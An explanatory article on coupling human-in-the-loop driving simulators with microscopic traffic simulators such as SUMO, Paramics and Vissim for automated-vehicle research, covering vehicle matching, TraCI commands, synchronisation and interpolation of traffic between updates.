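# Driving simulators coupled with microscopic traffic simulation for testing automated vehicles

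## What driving simulators and traffic simulators do, and why they are coupled

A person sits in a driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a road projected on screens, and drives down a virtual slip road towards a motorway. The driver cuts into a short gap in the nearest lane. The car behind brakes, then the one behind that, and the slowing travels back along the lane. A second program, the traffic simulator, runs alongside the driving simulator and moves all the other cars. It generates the braking in response to the driver's merge rather than following a script.

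In a coupled simulation, or co-simulation, two or more simulators exchange their states as they run. Here, one is a driving simulator, in which a person drives a virtual car in real time, and the other is a microscopic traffic simulator, software that moves each vehicle on a road network individually, by rules for following, lane changing and giving way. *Next Generation Human-in-the-loop Transportation Simulation Modeling* (Hulme, Huang and colleagues, 2010) calls the person's car the "subject vehicle"; many other papers call it the "ego vehicle". The traffic simulator's vehicles make up the surrounding traffic. Engineers say that such a set-up has a human in the loop, because a person's actions feed into the simulation while it runs. The simulation therefore has to keep up with real time.

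Much of the current interest in coupling driving and traffic simulators comes from work on automated vehicles, but the reasons for coupling them are older and start with the weaknesses of each simulator when used alone.

### Driving simulators and scripted traffic

Driving simulators vary widely in price and realism. Hulme and colleagues describe cheap ones in which the driver uses a keyboard or a game steering wheel at a desktop computer. In the most expensive and realistic ones, the driver sits in a car body surrounded by life-size screens, on a platform that tilts and shifts to imitate acceleration. In all of them, software calculates how the car responds to the driver's inputs and updates the view.

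Driving simulators are useful because they let researchers control the situations drivers face. Espié and Auberlet (2006) point out in *Joint Use of Driving Simulation and Traffic Simulation* that on a real road it is very hard to put a whole group of drivers into the same situation, and that some situations are too dangerous to try. In a simulator, forty people can face the same near miss on the same bend without anyone getting hurt.

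The weak part of a driving simulator is the other cars. *An integrated traffic-driving simulation framework* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) reports that in most simulators the accompanying traffic follows a program fixed in advance and does not react to the driver. A script might make a van pull out when the subject vehicle passes a certain point and then hold 50 km/h, even if the participant speeds past it, hangs back or swerves. In the merging case, a scripted car in the nearest lane would keep coming, and the participant would have to give way or hit it, so the simulator would be unsuitable for studying how drivers negotiate a merge.

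*A Novel Virtual Reality Traffic Simulation for Enhanced Traffic Safety Assessment* (2025) reviews several recent simulator studies and finds that they still use light traffic and simple scripts. In one of them, DeGuzman and Donmez compared ways of training 47 people to use driver assistance, with the other vehicles moving at a constant 50 km/h. In another, Shi and Liu tested how different speed limits for each lane affected the lane changes of 36 people, with only a few surrounding vehicles on predefined paths. The simplification seems more serious in the second study, because whether and how a person changes lanes depends heavily on what the neighbouring cars are doing and whether they will make room.

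Scripts have the advantage of exposing each participant to exactly defined situations. In *Coupling traffic and driving simulation*, Barthauer and Hafner (2018) report that the researcher Johan Olstam identified a trade-off in which more control over these situations tends to mean less realistic traffic. When the traffic reacts to participants, two who merge a second apart will meet different cars a kilometre later.

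### Traffic simulators and formula drivers

Traffic engineers turned to simulation to answer different questions, such as whether a new signal timing would shorten a queue or whether a roundabout would carry more cars than the junction it replaced. The best-known microscopic packages include SUMO, an open-source package from the German Aerospace Center, and the commercial products Vissim, Aimsun and Paramics. They typically output average speeds, delays and queue lengths across a network that may cover a whole region, far more road than a driving simulator normally handles.

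No person drives in these programs. Each simulated vehicle accelerates towards a speed it "wants" when the road ahead is clear, and follows the vehicle in front when it is not. A car-following model does the second part: a formula that gives a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and their speed difference. Many such formulas rest on a safe gap. Alms and colleagues, in a paper for the SUMO User Conference, write the gap in SUMO's default model as

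g = vτ + v²/2b − V²/2b

Here v is the follower's speed, V is the leader's speed, τ is the follower's reaction time and b is the braking rate of both. The first term is the distance the follower covers before reacting, the second is its braking distance, and the third is the leader's braking distance, which gives the follower extra room to stop. A follower with this much room can stop in time even if the leader brakes hard.

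Suppose that, in the merge, the car on the motorway travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the merging car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the reaction time is one second and the braking rate is 4.5 m/s². The safe gap is then about 61 metres, so if the merging car enters 35 metres ahead, a follower governed by this rule brakes. Yet the merging car is speeding up, and once it reaches 30 m/s the safe gap shrinks to 30 metres. Espié and Auberlet use the same situation to criticise the model that Peter Gipps published in 1981, which works on a similar principle and which several commercial packages adopted. They argue that the model makes the simulated driver brake, whereas a real driver recognises that the gap is only temporarily too short and accepts it for a few seconds.

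Besides accepting short margins, people misjudge speeds, look away and pull out when they should not. Hou and colleagues cite a warning from the researcher Jeffery Archer in 2000 that the available models lacked the detail for safety evaluation, which needs drivers who make errors of perception, decision and action. SUMO's models are all designed to avoid collisions under normal traffic conditions, as Alms and colleagues note. Its manual explains how to cause crashes deliberately, either by overriding the safe speed and switching off the safety checks or by setting the models to drive less safely. This design is sensible for studying queue lengths, but it leaves out most of what causes crashes.

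There is a further difficulty, and to my mind it is the hardest of these to patch.

Engineers fit these formulas to measured traffic, so the formulas can reproduce only what has been observed. Espié and Auberlet stress that when the road, the signs or the cars change, drivers may change their habits, often in ways the designers did not expect. They accept that this hardly matters for studies of capacity or average speed, but it matters a great deal for studies of safety or of new kinds of cars.

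### Why automated vehicles sharpened the need

An automated vehicle is one in which software controls steering and speed for part or all of a trip. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels:

- Level 0, no driving automation. The car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but only for a moment.
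- Level 1, driver assistance. The system handles either steering or speed, and the person still drives.
- Level 2, partial automation. The system handles both, and the person must watch the road throughout.
- Level 3, conditional automation. The system drives, and the person must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4, high automation. The system drives without needing a person, but only in limited areas or conditions.
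- Level 5, full automation. The system can drive anywhere.

The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a side street. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) also exchanges messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment, such as a warning that a car three places ahead has started to brake.

Level 1 and 2 features are common in new cars. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes Level 3 as not widely available to consumers and Levels 4 and 5 as not on sale at all. Waymo's driverless taxis, which SFMTA's *Levels of Automation* (2023) lists among the vehicles that strive for Level 4, already run on public roads. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. The United States had 298 million registered vehicles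 in 2024, according to *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), a statistical survey by FHWA, the federal highway agency. That is roughly one Waymo for every 75,000 vehicles, and the planned fleet would make it one for every 15,000. People in a few cities meet these cars often, but on most roads a researcher could wait a very long time to see one merge, let alone to see how drivers behave when a third of the traffic is automated.

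There is little traffic from which to fit a formula for how people drive among automated vehicles, and formulas for ordinary driving are a poor substitute. Espié and Auberlet saw this problem in studies of an early form of adaptive cruise control, which uses a following formula to adjust a car's speed to the car ahead. They observe that if the simulated human also obeys a following formula, the study only compares two formulas. It cannot reveal that real drivers in dense traffic keep shorter gaps than the system does and dislike the system for that reason.

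In a 2015 survey of simulation tools, Hou, Zhao and colleagues note that field trials of connected vehicles are costly and cannot expose drivers to danger, which limits them to mature technology. A driving simulator can put a person in simulated traffic with a vehicle that does not exist yet. *SUMO Roundabout Simulation with Human in the Loop* argues that only tests with a human in the loop can show whether that person feels safe and comfortable in mixed traffic.

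The person must also meet traffic that fits the conditions being studied, but that traffic depends partly on how people drive. Suppose automated cars keep closer gaps than people do. To learn how a driver behaves among them, researchers need simulated traffic that already keeps those gaps. How this traffic flows depends in turn on how drivers respond to it. Punzo and Ciuffo (2011), in *Integration of driving and traffic simulation*, complain that researchers generally evaluated the effects on individuals and on traffic separately. With a coupled simulation, researchers can repeatedly observe people, change the traffic model to match, and put people back into the changed traffic.

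Coupling usually adds one human driver to traffic that is otherwise simulated. In the opening example, a person decided to merge, but a car-following model controlled the braking behind them. If that model makes the cars brake too hard, the queue will be wrong even if the person drove naturally. Punzo and Ciuffo see this as a reason for coupling, because a participant can behave badly in front of the simulated cars and researchers can see whether the cars respond plausibly. They regard this as apparently the only way to test such models for safety work.

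### From ARCHISIM to the four requirements

The idea of a shared simulation goes back to the early 1990s and the French transport research institute INRETS. Its psychologists had filmed drivers' journeys in an instrumented car, then asked the drivers to watch the video and explain their decisions. INRETS researchers used the findings to build ARCHISIM, a traffic simulator in which each simulated driver chooses a lane and an acceleration based on a description of the road, the signs and the other road users nearby. *Microscopic traffic simulation and driver behaviour modelling* (Espié, Saad and colleagues, 1994) already describes ARCHISIM as designed to connect to interactive driving simulators. This was fairly natural, since ARCHISIM could treat a person in a simulator cab as one more road user.

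A later study of a "Stop&Go" system, which follows the car ahead at low speed, shows why the French group wanted to combine the two kinds of simulator. Espié and Auberlet report that 21 people drove an arterial road in the INRETS simulator, with ARCHISIM supplying the traffic. The researchers suspected that drivers might change lanes more often to escape the system's control. They found no increase, so they did not change how simulated drivers chose lanes when they equipped vehicles in ARCHISIM with the system. They then simulated peak-hour traffic on an urban motorway. Over a 1.5 km stretch, the average number of stops per vehicle fell from 7.85 with no equipped vehicles to 4.63 when 20% had the system, and to 0.89 when all did.

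These effects are large but deserve some caution, because the lane-change finding came from a small group on a different kind of road, and the drop in stops depends on the formulas for both the equipped and the ordinary cars. Still, it was new to first watch people use a device that was not yet on the road and then scale up their behavior to a whole stream of traffic.

Other groups started from traffic simulation. *Improving the Representation of Individual Vehicles in Traffic Micro-Simulation Modeling* (Jenkins, Rilett and Engelbrecht, 2002) proposed giving a test driver control of one vehicle in a traffic simulation, with overtaking as an example. The researchers expected this to give the traffic simulator a real driver and the driver better traffic. *A Virtual-Reality Based Integrated Driving-Traffic Simulation System* (Jin and Lam, 2003) dealt with the effect of intelligent transport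 systems, such as electronic signs that advise drivers on routes. Hulme and colleagues describe Jin and Lam's proposal as a link between Vissim and a driving simulator. The work was preliminary, and Hou and colleagues found no validation of the combined system in it.

Punzo and Ciuffo worked with two existing products, the driving simulation software SCANeR and the traffic simulator Aimsun. They had presented a first version with a colleague in Ciuffo, Punzo and Torrieri (2007), in *Integrated Environment of Driving and Traffic Simulation*. Their 2011 paper had a longer reach than the particular pairing, because it set out what any such link has to get right. Hou and colleagues list its four requirements:

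1. The roads in the two simulators must match accurately. Otherwise a car that is safely in its lane in one program may be on the verge, or floating above the tarmac, in the other.
2. Both programs must stay synchronised with real time. A traffic simulator working alone can run as fast or as slowly as the computer allows, but a person in a cab cannot.
3. The rates at which the programs update their calculations must be consistent, or the surrounding cars will seem to jump along the road.
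4. The system must manage the display of the surrounding traffic, since the traffic simulator may be moving vehicles across a whole network while the driver sees only those nearby.

Later groups have met these requirements in many ways, partly because they rarely used the same products. Barthauer and Hafner remark that almost every team came up with a new combination. They suggest this is because there are few serious driving simulators, their hardware and software are tightly bound together, and switching requires money and training. The next sections discuss the requirements, starting with how the person's car enters the traffic simulation.

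## How the human driver's car enters the traffic simulation

Engineers use one of the traffic simulator's vehicles to represent the human driver's car. They override its driver model (the formulas that choose its speed and lane) and continually update its position to match where the person has driven.

Adding the human driver's car to the traffic simulation is fairly simple on a straight road with a careful driver. Problems arise because the two programs describe a car differently. In a driving simulator, a car can be anywhere and point in any direction. A traffic simulator usually records which lane a car is in and how far along it is, and handles a car outside any lane poorly.

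### One cycle in the Buffalo simulator

At the University at Buffalo, Hou and colleagues linked Paramics to their own driving simulator. The driver sits in the front cabin of a 1999 Ford Contour, mounted on an electric platform that can shift and tilt in every direction. Four screens show the views ahead, behind and to each side.

A cycle begins with the steering wheel and pedals. Their positions go to a vehicle dynamics model, a program that calculates how a car would respond to them. The Buffalo team used the "bicycle model", which treats the two tyres at each end of the car as one and leaves out the roll of the body. In its simplest form, which also ignores tyre slip, the model comes down to three equations:

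dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

Here x and y give the car's position, θ is its heading, v its speed, L the distance between its axles and δ the angle of the front wheels. If a car with axles 2.7 metres apart travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with its front wheels turned by two degrees, its heading changes by about 11 degrees per second. In one Buffalo cycle, which lasts one sixtieth of a second, the car moves forward 25 cm and turns by just under 0.2 degrees. The Buffalo version also calculates tyre forces and slip, which determine, among other things, when the driver hears the tyres squeal.

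Some of these results go straight back to the driver. The platform turns the calculated accelerations into movement, but it can travel only a short distance, so the software scales the movements down. The software also tilts the cab so that the driver's weight imitates the push of a long acceleration.

The car's speed, position and heading also go to the interface software, which the researchers call the Intermediary Simulation Middleware, and it passes them to Paramics. Before the drive, Paramics runs alone for a warm-up period that fills the roads with a calibrated level of congestion. The researchers then select one vehicle in that traffic as the subject vehicle. The middleware takes full control of it and overrides its driver model with the person's actions. From then on, the Paramics vehicle mirrors the car the person is driving in the simulator.

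Paramics moves the other vehicles using their driver models, which account for the subject vehicle's new position. The middleware passes their positions and orientations, along with the state of the traffic lights, from Paramics to the driving simulator. Paramics updates at most 30 times a second and the cab needs 60 updates, so the middleware estimates the missing frames. The screens show the new scene, the driver reacts, and the next cycle begins.

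Hou and colleagues rebuilt the scenery in the driving simulator because Paramics' own 3D view could not fill several screens smoothly. It also did not show brake lights or indicators, which a driver needs to see when following another car at rush hour.

The middleware can also replace the other vehicles' error-free driver models with ones that make a vehicle run a red light, hit the car in front or respond to a collision warning.

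### A fast loop inside a slower one

The cycle contains two loops. One runs from the driver through the vehicle model and back to the driver's screens and seat. The other also includes the traffic simulator and can be slower, because people notice a late response from their own steering wheel sooner than one from a car forty metres ahead.

The Milan simulator in *SUMO Roundabout Simulation with Human in the Loop* runs the driver's car and the traffic in separate loops. Its vehicle model, which has 14 degrees of freedom, runs once every millisecond and writes the car's state to a shared database. The platform's controller and the graphics computers read the car's motion from there without waiting for SUMO. Every five milliseconds, a server also sends the state to a short Python script. The script updates the car's position in SUMO, advances SUMO by five milliseconds, reads the states of all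 other vehicles and sends them back to the database. The software shifts these vehicles slightly onto smoother paths before displaying them, because SUMO's own paths through the roundabout look unnatural from a driver's seat.

When several people share the same traffic, it makes sense to simulate their vehicles and the surrounding traffic on different computers. Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten (2026), in *CARLAverse*, connect drivers, cyclists and pedestrians through CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They note that the forces in a steering wheel often need more than 100 updates a second, and up to 1,000 to feel stable. Each participant's computer therefore simulates their own vehicle, while a central server handles the surrounding traffic. They argue that linking CARLA to the traffic simulator SUMO is not enough by itself, because the link coordinates simulated vehicles but does not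 give each person immediate feedback. The design is plausible, but they leave the measurements needed to confirm it to companion papers.

In outline, the whole cycle looks like this:

```
run the traffic simulator alone until the roads have filled
choose the subject vehicle and give it a route

repeat until the drive ends:
    repeat several times:                    # fast loop
        read the steering wheel and pedals
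        calculate the car's new x, y, heading and speed
        update the driver's view and the platform

    place the subject vehicle at x, y, heading
    pass on its speed
    advance the traffic by one time step     # slower loop
    read the other vehicles and the signals
    draw them on the driver's screens
```

Driving software can replace the person with little change to the loop. In *E-CoDrive* (2026), Autoware Mini drives the subject vehicle, SUMO manages the traffic, and CARLA synchronizes all the simulators every 0.05 seconds. The fast inner loop matters much less because no person has to feel the steering.

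Bringing the simulated traffic into the driving simulator can be harder than sending the driver's car to the traffic simulation. Barthauer and Hafner wrote a plug-in for SILAB, the driving simulation software at the Technical University of Braunschweig, that copied the driver's car into SUMO and fetched SUMO's traffic light states. But in 2018 SILAB did not yet let outside programs control its surrounding vehicles, so the driver could not see SUMO's cars, even though they could respond to the driver.

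### Turning a free position into a lane

Paramics locates a vehicle by its link (a stretch of road between two junctions), its lane and its distance to the end of the link. The Buffalo driving simulator gives the car's position as coordinates, so Hou and colleagues wrote routines that search for the best-matching link and lane and calculate the remaining distance.

On a straight road, the car's coordinates are easy to convert into a lane and a distance along the link. For example, a link might run due east for 200 metres, with its left edge starting at (100, 50) and lanes 3.5 metres wide. If the driver's car is at (160, 44.2) and points three degrees to the right, it is 60 metres along the link, with 140 metres remaining. It is 5.8 metres from the left edge, which puts it in the second lane from the left, 55 cm to the right of that lane's centre. The traffic simulator receives the link, the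 lane and the remaining distance, but not the 55 cm offset or the three-degree angle.

In Buffalo's first prototype, the steering wheel worked almost like a switch that moved the car from one lane to the next. The researchers fixed this by drawing the scene from the driving simulator's own coordinates, which let the driver steer smoothly within a lane.

That helps the driver, but the surrounding vehicles still don't receive the missing information. If a participant drifts towards the next lane for three seconds, a simulator that stores only the lane keeps the car in its original lane for those three seconds, then switches it over instantly. A real driver alongside would probably have braked or moved away before the switch. The problem is greatest in studies of distraction or drowsiness, where drifting is the behaviour being studied.

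Paramics lets outside programs read and override a vehicle's position and orientation only while the vehicle is on a link, and the area inside a junction belongs to no link. To the person driving the simulator, turning cars therefore seemed to change heading abruptly. Hou and colleagues added a routine that turns each car gradually from the direction of the road it leaves to that of the road it enters.

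### SUMO's moveToXY command

Outside programs control SUMO through its Traffic Control Interface (TraCI). According to the *TraCI* documentation, SUMO acts as a server and waits for one or more client programs to connect, then advances one time step each time they request it. If there are several clients, SUMO handles their commands in a fixed order and advances only after all of them have requested the step. *OpenCAMS* (2025) uses this mechanism to run three simulators together. SUMO first moves the traffic. OMNeT++, a communication network simulator, then reads the positions and simulates the radio messages. Finally, CARLA moves its copies of the cars and simulates their sensors. The combined simulation can run only as fast as its slowest program, which is a problem only when a person is driving.

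Exchanging data with the traffic simulation takes time. SUMO's developers timed a model of Bologna with 9,000 vehicles over 5,000 steps. The simulation took 8 seconds on its own and 90 seconds when a Python program also retrieved every vehicle's position at every step. Subscriptions, through which SUMO sends chosen values automatically, cut this to 42 seconds. When speed matters, the developers recommend Libsumo, a version of SUMO that runs inside the client program.

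TraCI's main command for an outside car is moveToXY. It takes a position, a heading and, optionally, the road and lane where the car should be. SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* documentation contains several details that are easy to get wrong:

- The position refers to the centre of the front bumper. If the vehicle model reports the middle of a 4.5-metre car, the interface software must add 2.25 metres in the direction of travel, or the car behind will stop too early.
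- Headings run clockwise from north, whereas the equations above measure them anticlockwise from the x-axis.
- SUMO carries out the move after the normal vehicle movements of that step, so the other vehicles can respond to the new position only in the next step.
- A separate command, setPreviousSpeed, makes the others react as if the car had driven at a given speed in the previous step. Their following formulas depend on that speed as well as on the gap.

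The keepRoute setting determines how freely SUMO may place the car. A route in SUMO is the list of roads planned for a vehicle.

| keepRoute | Where SUMO puts the car | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | On the nearest road in the whole network | If that road is not on the car's route, it becomes the entire route |
| 1 | On the nearest road along the existing route | The command fails if the route is more than 100 metres away |
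| 2 | At the exact position, on or off the road | Off the road, the car stands still between commands |
| 3 | At the exact position, within 100 metres of the route | The command fails if the driver strays further |

Adding 4 to any of these values makes SUMO ignore lane permissions, so a participant can drive in a bus lane. With a value of 0 or 1, SUMO centres the car in the lane, unless the user has switched on the more detailed "sublane" model. It keeps the heading from the command for drawing and output files.

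When it is free to search the whole network, SUMO gives each nearby lane a score and picks the highest. The source code of Eclipse SUMO contains the formula, which in simplified notation is

score = (0.5/T)(1 − d/D) + 0.35(1 − α/180) + I + 0.1R + 0.1E

T is the time step in seconds, and d is the car's distance from the lane, which is zero if the car is inside it. D is the largest such distance among the candidate lanes, capped at a standard lane width of 3.2 metres. α is the difference in degrees between the car's heading and the lane's. I is 1 if the interface software specified this lane, R is 1 if the lane is on the car's route, and E is normally 1 if the car was already on that road.

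The time step in the first term can change which lane SUMO chooses. Suppose a driver on a two-way road lets the middle of the front bumper stray 20 cm over the centre line, with other roads nearby and no lane named in the command. At a time step of 0.1 seconds, the driver's own lane scores 5.24 and the oncoming lane 5.00, so SUMO keeps the car in its own lane. At 0.01 seconds, the scores are 47.4 and 50.0, so SUMO places the car in the oncoming lane. Naming the driver's own lane in the command would add only one point to its score, which is too little to change the result.

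According to a comment in the code, this weighting is used because a small position error in a short step can imply a huge speed error. For example, an error of 20 cm in 0.01 seconds amounts to 20 m/s. The result suits a driver who is overtaking, but not one who only touches the line. Setting keepRoute to 1 avoids the problem as long as the participant stays on the planned route, because that route does not include the oncoming lane.

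Matching has also failed because of software bugs. In 2016 Ordóñez-Hurtado, a researcher at University College Dublin, reported that SUMO often moved his vehicle to the wrong lane or even the wrong road, sometimes against its direction of travel. He had found this by colouring the vehicle red when its heading differed from the road's by more than 45 degrees. Jakob Erdmann (2016), a SUMO developer, replied that he and his colleagues had just found and fixed a fault in moveToXY. The check is still worth copying, since a mismatched car may look normal from the driver's seat.

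### Vissim, Paramics and Aimsun

PTV Group sells a driving simulator interface as an add-on to its traffic simulator, Vissim. According to PTV Group's *Network settings for the driving simulator*, the user chooses a vehicle type for the outside simulator to control and can add up to 1,000 such vehicles and 1,000 pedestrians. Switching on the ControlledByVissim attribute returns control of a vehicle to Vissim, which drives it along a set route until the user switches the attribute off. Researchers could use this to bring the participant's car to the start of the stretch of road they want to study without a human driving. CARLA can also connect to Vissim, but users need to buy the add-on first, according to CARLA's *PTV-Vissim co-simulation* guide.

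Vissim also accepts an external driver model. PTV Group's *Activating external driver model via Driver Model DLL file* describes it as a C or C++ program that the user activates for a vehicle type and that returns its results to Vissim. The vehicle still belongs to Vissim's network and obeys some of its rules. According to the guide to RealSim, an interface that works this way, a vehicle that Vissim has routed to turn left will ignore an outside command to change lanes if the change conflicts with the turn.

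The guide's workaround is to create a vehicle type only for the subject vehicle and exempt that type from Vissim's routing decisions. The user then pauses the simulation at a chosen second and inserts the vehicle at a given link, lane, distance and speed. The vehicle goes straight on until it leaves the network, so this method can't be used for experiments in which the participant has to turn.

According to the Buffalo account, Paramics has no ready-made command comparable to moveToXY. Its Programmer module lets users read and change values in the simulation and add their own driver behaviour. Hou and colleagues chose Paramics mainly for this module, which gave them a lot of freedom, but they had to write the lane matching and error handling themselves.

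Aimsun's manual describes commands for a "tracked" vehicle, including one that forces its speed and another that sets its target lane. These commands suit a car that stays within lanes. Extra conditions apply to the lane command where a side lane merges into the main road.

### When the traffic simulator loses the car

Paramics assumes that vehicles stay within their lanes and stop at stop lines, but people in driving simulators don't always do so. When a participant in Buffalo made such a mistake, Paramics lost track of the car. Hou and colleagues used several functions of the programming module to override these assumptions and make Paramics tolerate driving errors. This was essential because safety researchers want to observe those errors, and the simulator would otherwise fail when they occurred.

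SUMO had similar trouble with cars that left the road on purpose. In 2016 a user, Erik Newton, wanted the driver in his simulator to pull over and let the traffic pass. SUMO either moved the car back onto the road or removed it, and when it removed the car, Newton also lost his subscription to the positions of all the other vehicles. Erdmann (2016) suggested a parking stop or the sublane model, which lets a car move to the side of the road. Setting keepRoute to 2 now covers this case more directly. However, Marc, in *Remote controlled vehicle in SUMO using TraCI's movetoXY()*, reported that in version 0.32 this setting worked within about a car's width of a lane, but that SUMO's window stopped responding when the car went further off the road.

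The human driver's car can also disappear from the middle of the road. This kept happening to a user named Liang, usually near junctions. Erdmann (2017), in *Manually drive a car in SUMO*, traced the fault to timing. Liang's program sent a moveToXY command about every 50 milliseconds, but SUMO advanced in 10-millisecond steps, so it drove the car by its own formulas in about four out of five steps. Liang had also set keepRoute to 0, which can shorten the route to a single road. If the car reached the end of that road during a step without a command, SUMO treated its trip as complete and removed it.

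Even if the car remains in the simulation, the result is wrong. At 15 m/s it travels 60 cm in those four steps, during which SUMO may brake it for a red light that the human driver is about to run. The next command returns it to its true position.

To keep SUMO from driving the human's car, the interface software must send it a command for every simulation step. If the driving simulator cannot supply positions that often, the interface software can calculate the ones in between. Klischat, Dragoi and colleagues do this for motion-planning software in *Coupling SUMO with a Motion Planning Framework for Automated Vehicles*. The interface software must also have SUMO run only one step at a time, because if SUMO runs several steps per request, it will control the car for most of them.

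Other vehicles may also ignore the human driver's car while it is in the simulation. In 2019 Lukas Stratmann found that vehicles from the side roads consistently failed to give way to his car at a junction where it had priority. Jakob Erdmann (2019), in *Preventing vehicles moved via moveToXY from being ignored*, explained that SUMO's vehicles give way only to a car whose route leads past the junction. A car that moveToXY has placed without a route has only its current road as a route, so other vehicles do not give way to it at the junction. Erdmann's workaround is to use the command convertRoad to find the road that matches a point further ahead, then use changeTarget to make that road the car's destination.

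This failure worries me more than a vanished car would, because it is easier to overlook.

A participant who has to brake for a van pulling out of a side road will blame the van driver for being aggressive, and the researcher may record the braking as a normal reaction to a traffic conflict. The remedy also requires the interface software to set a destination for the participant's car before the participant has shown where they are going. This is easy if the researchers tell participants which way to turn. If participants choose freely, the software has to predict the turn from the indicator or the lane, and correct the prediction after an unexpected turn.

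In *vehicle scope data after calling moveToXY* (2019), a discussion on SUMO's mailing list, Erdmann notes that SUMO also needs the car's route to report the next traffic light, or the vehicle ahead if that vehicle is already on another road. The user in that discussion had supplied a route but still received a meaningless value for the car's lane-change state. The value became correct only after SUMO had controlled the car for at least one step.

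The last of these failures occurs during lane changes. When one of SUMO's own vehicles is about to change lanes, SUMO notifies the vehicles in the target lane, and they slow down to make room. Klischat and colleagues point out that moveToXY sends no such notice, so other vehicles react to the human driver's car only once it has entered their lane.

The researchers demonstrated the effect on a simulated motorway, with planning software driving the car. The car began to change lanes at 5.2 seconds. A vehicle in the rightmost lane, which had received no notice of the change, started to overtake into the same space, and the car had to abandon the change at 6.1 seconds. When the researchers used SUMO's changeLane command throughout the manoeuvre, the other vehicle stayed in its lane and the car completed the change. This is a single scenario, but it isolates the cause well because only the command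 differed.

With changeLane, SUMO steers its copy of the car through the manoeuvre, and the copy may drift from the planner's path. If it drifts by more than a set distance, the interface software goes back to moveToXY.

The method is harder to apply to a human driver. Planning software can output its intended path for the next two seconds, and the interface can check whether that path crosses into another lane. A human driver supplies no such path, so the interface would have to infer the intention to change lanes from the indicator, which some drivers do not use, or from the first turn of the steering wheel. Without this inference, the simulated drivers will be less cooperative than real ones when a participant tries to merge into dense traffic, because they will not make room until the participant's car is already in their lane.

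## Update rates, synchronisation and delay

Driving simulators update much more often than traffic simulators. *SUMO Roundabout Simulation with Human in the Loop* reviews earlier couplings and finds that the driving simulators advance in steps of 1 to 33 milliseconds, while traffic simulators commonly use steps of 0.1 to 1 second. Engineers who couple the two have to decide what the driver sees between traffic updates and what happens when one program falls behind.

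The driving simulator updates more often than the traffic simulation because a driver notices a late or jerky response almost at once, while queue lengths and average speeds hardly depend on a car's exact position at a given hundredth of a second. Longer steps also greatly reduce computation. Simulating an hour of traffic requires moving each vehicle 3,600 times with one-second steps and 720,000 times with 5-millisecond steps.

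### How far a delay moves a car

If the positions of the surrounding cars are 0.1 seconds old when they appear on the screen, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) appears 3 metres behind its true position. The driver's own car is nearly up to date, because its position reaches the screen without passing through the traffic simulator. A leading car therefore looks 3 metres too close, while a following or oncoming car looks 3 metres too far away. A driver waiting to turn across an oncoming car's path has 0.1 seconds less than it seems.

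A delay in displaying the traffic simulator's vehicles can distort a study's results even if nobody notices it. A participant who wants to stay 30 metres behind the leader will adjust the gap on the screen to 30 metres, while the true gap is 33 metres. If the researchers measure the gap in the traffic simulator, the participant will look 10% more cautious than they meant to be. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, the error is only 15 cm, which hardly matters at that distance.

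### Interpolation and extrapolation

If the screen showed each car at its latest known position, the traffic would stand still for several frames and then jump. There are two common ways to fill in the cars' positions between updates.

Interpolation waits for the next position and then moves the car smoothly from the old one to the new one. The motion looks good, but it is about one traffic step late. With a step of 0.1 seconds, this delay causes the 3-metre error above.

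Extrapolation doesn't wait. It assumes that the car will carry on as before, usually at constant speed, and draws it where it should be by now. The car appears in the right place as long as the assumption holds. If the car brakes, the picture is wrong by

error = ½ a t²

where a is the braking rate and t is the time since the last update. Under emergency braking at 8 m/s², the error after 0.1 seconds is 0.04 metres. After 5 milliseconds it is a tenth of a millimetre. It only becomes serious with long steps: after a full second the car would be 4 metres out of place.

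On these figures, extrapolation is far better for a car on a straight road. Its errors are small, but they appear as jolts because the software corrects the car's position at every update. During hard braking, the leader would jump by 4 cm ten times a second, just when the driver is watching it most closely. Cars will also seem to twitch on bends if the software extrapolates in a straight line. At 10 m/s, a car on a roundabout with a radius of 15 metres turns by almost 4 degrees in a tenth of a second.

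Neither method can show an event before the update that contains it. If the leader starts to brake just after an update, the driver sees no sign of it until the next one, however the software fills the frames in between. The same applies to brake lights, which cannot be interpolated because they are either on or off.

Lane changes also cause problems, because traffic simulators often move a car into the next lane instantaneously. With a lane 3.2 metres wide and a step of 0.1 seconds, interpolation would move the car sideways at 32 m/s. The software has to spread the move over a few seconds to look realistic, and during that time the car on the screen and the car in the traffic simulator are in different places.

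In principle, interpolation can avoid delay if the traffic simulator runs one step ahead of the driver, so that the next position is always available. However, the simulator then computes the surrounding cars' next moves before the driver has made theirs, so the cars appear in the right place but respond to the driver one step later.

### Three solutions

The University at Buffalo simulator had the smallest mismatch in update rates, with Paramics updating 30 times a second and the screens 60 times. In the first version, the surrounding cars moved only on every other frame. Hou and colleagues report that participants did not find the motion smooth enough, and that removing the "flutter" required at least 60 updates a second. The interface software now estimates the cars' positions for the frames between Paramics updates.

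The paper describes this as interpolation in one passage and as extrapolation from the latest data in another. The choice makes little difference at these rates. Interpolation would delay the traffic by at least one frame, or half a metre at 30 m/s, while extrapolating over one frame would misplace a vehicle by about a millimetre under emergency braking.

The Buffalo team also had to deal with bursts of data. Traffic lights need fewer updates than cars, but their states all arrived at once. The software now stores these states and sends them in small packets over several cycles.

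The gap is wider in FHWA's own simulator, a car cab on a moving platform with seven projectors. According to the agency's *Cooperative Driving Automation—Highway Driving Simulator Architecture* (2025), the simulator draws more than 120 frames a second, and this rate sets the pace for the rest of the system. At each step the main program waits for all its subprocesses to finish, so any that needs more than a sixtieth of a second will probably have to run asynchronously, at its own pace. Vissim runs this way, at 10 updates a second, and the software interpolates its vehicles' positions between updates. If the software waits for each new Vissim position before drawing the movement towards that position, the displayed traffic will be almost 0.1 seconds late.

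The rear and side mirrors run asynchronously too, and FHWA warns that this can cause visual discrepancies. The simulator can also run without a fixed frame rate, drawing each scene as fast as it can. This lets slow programs take part in the main loop, but the driver sees fewer frames.

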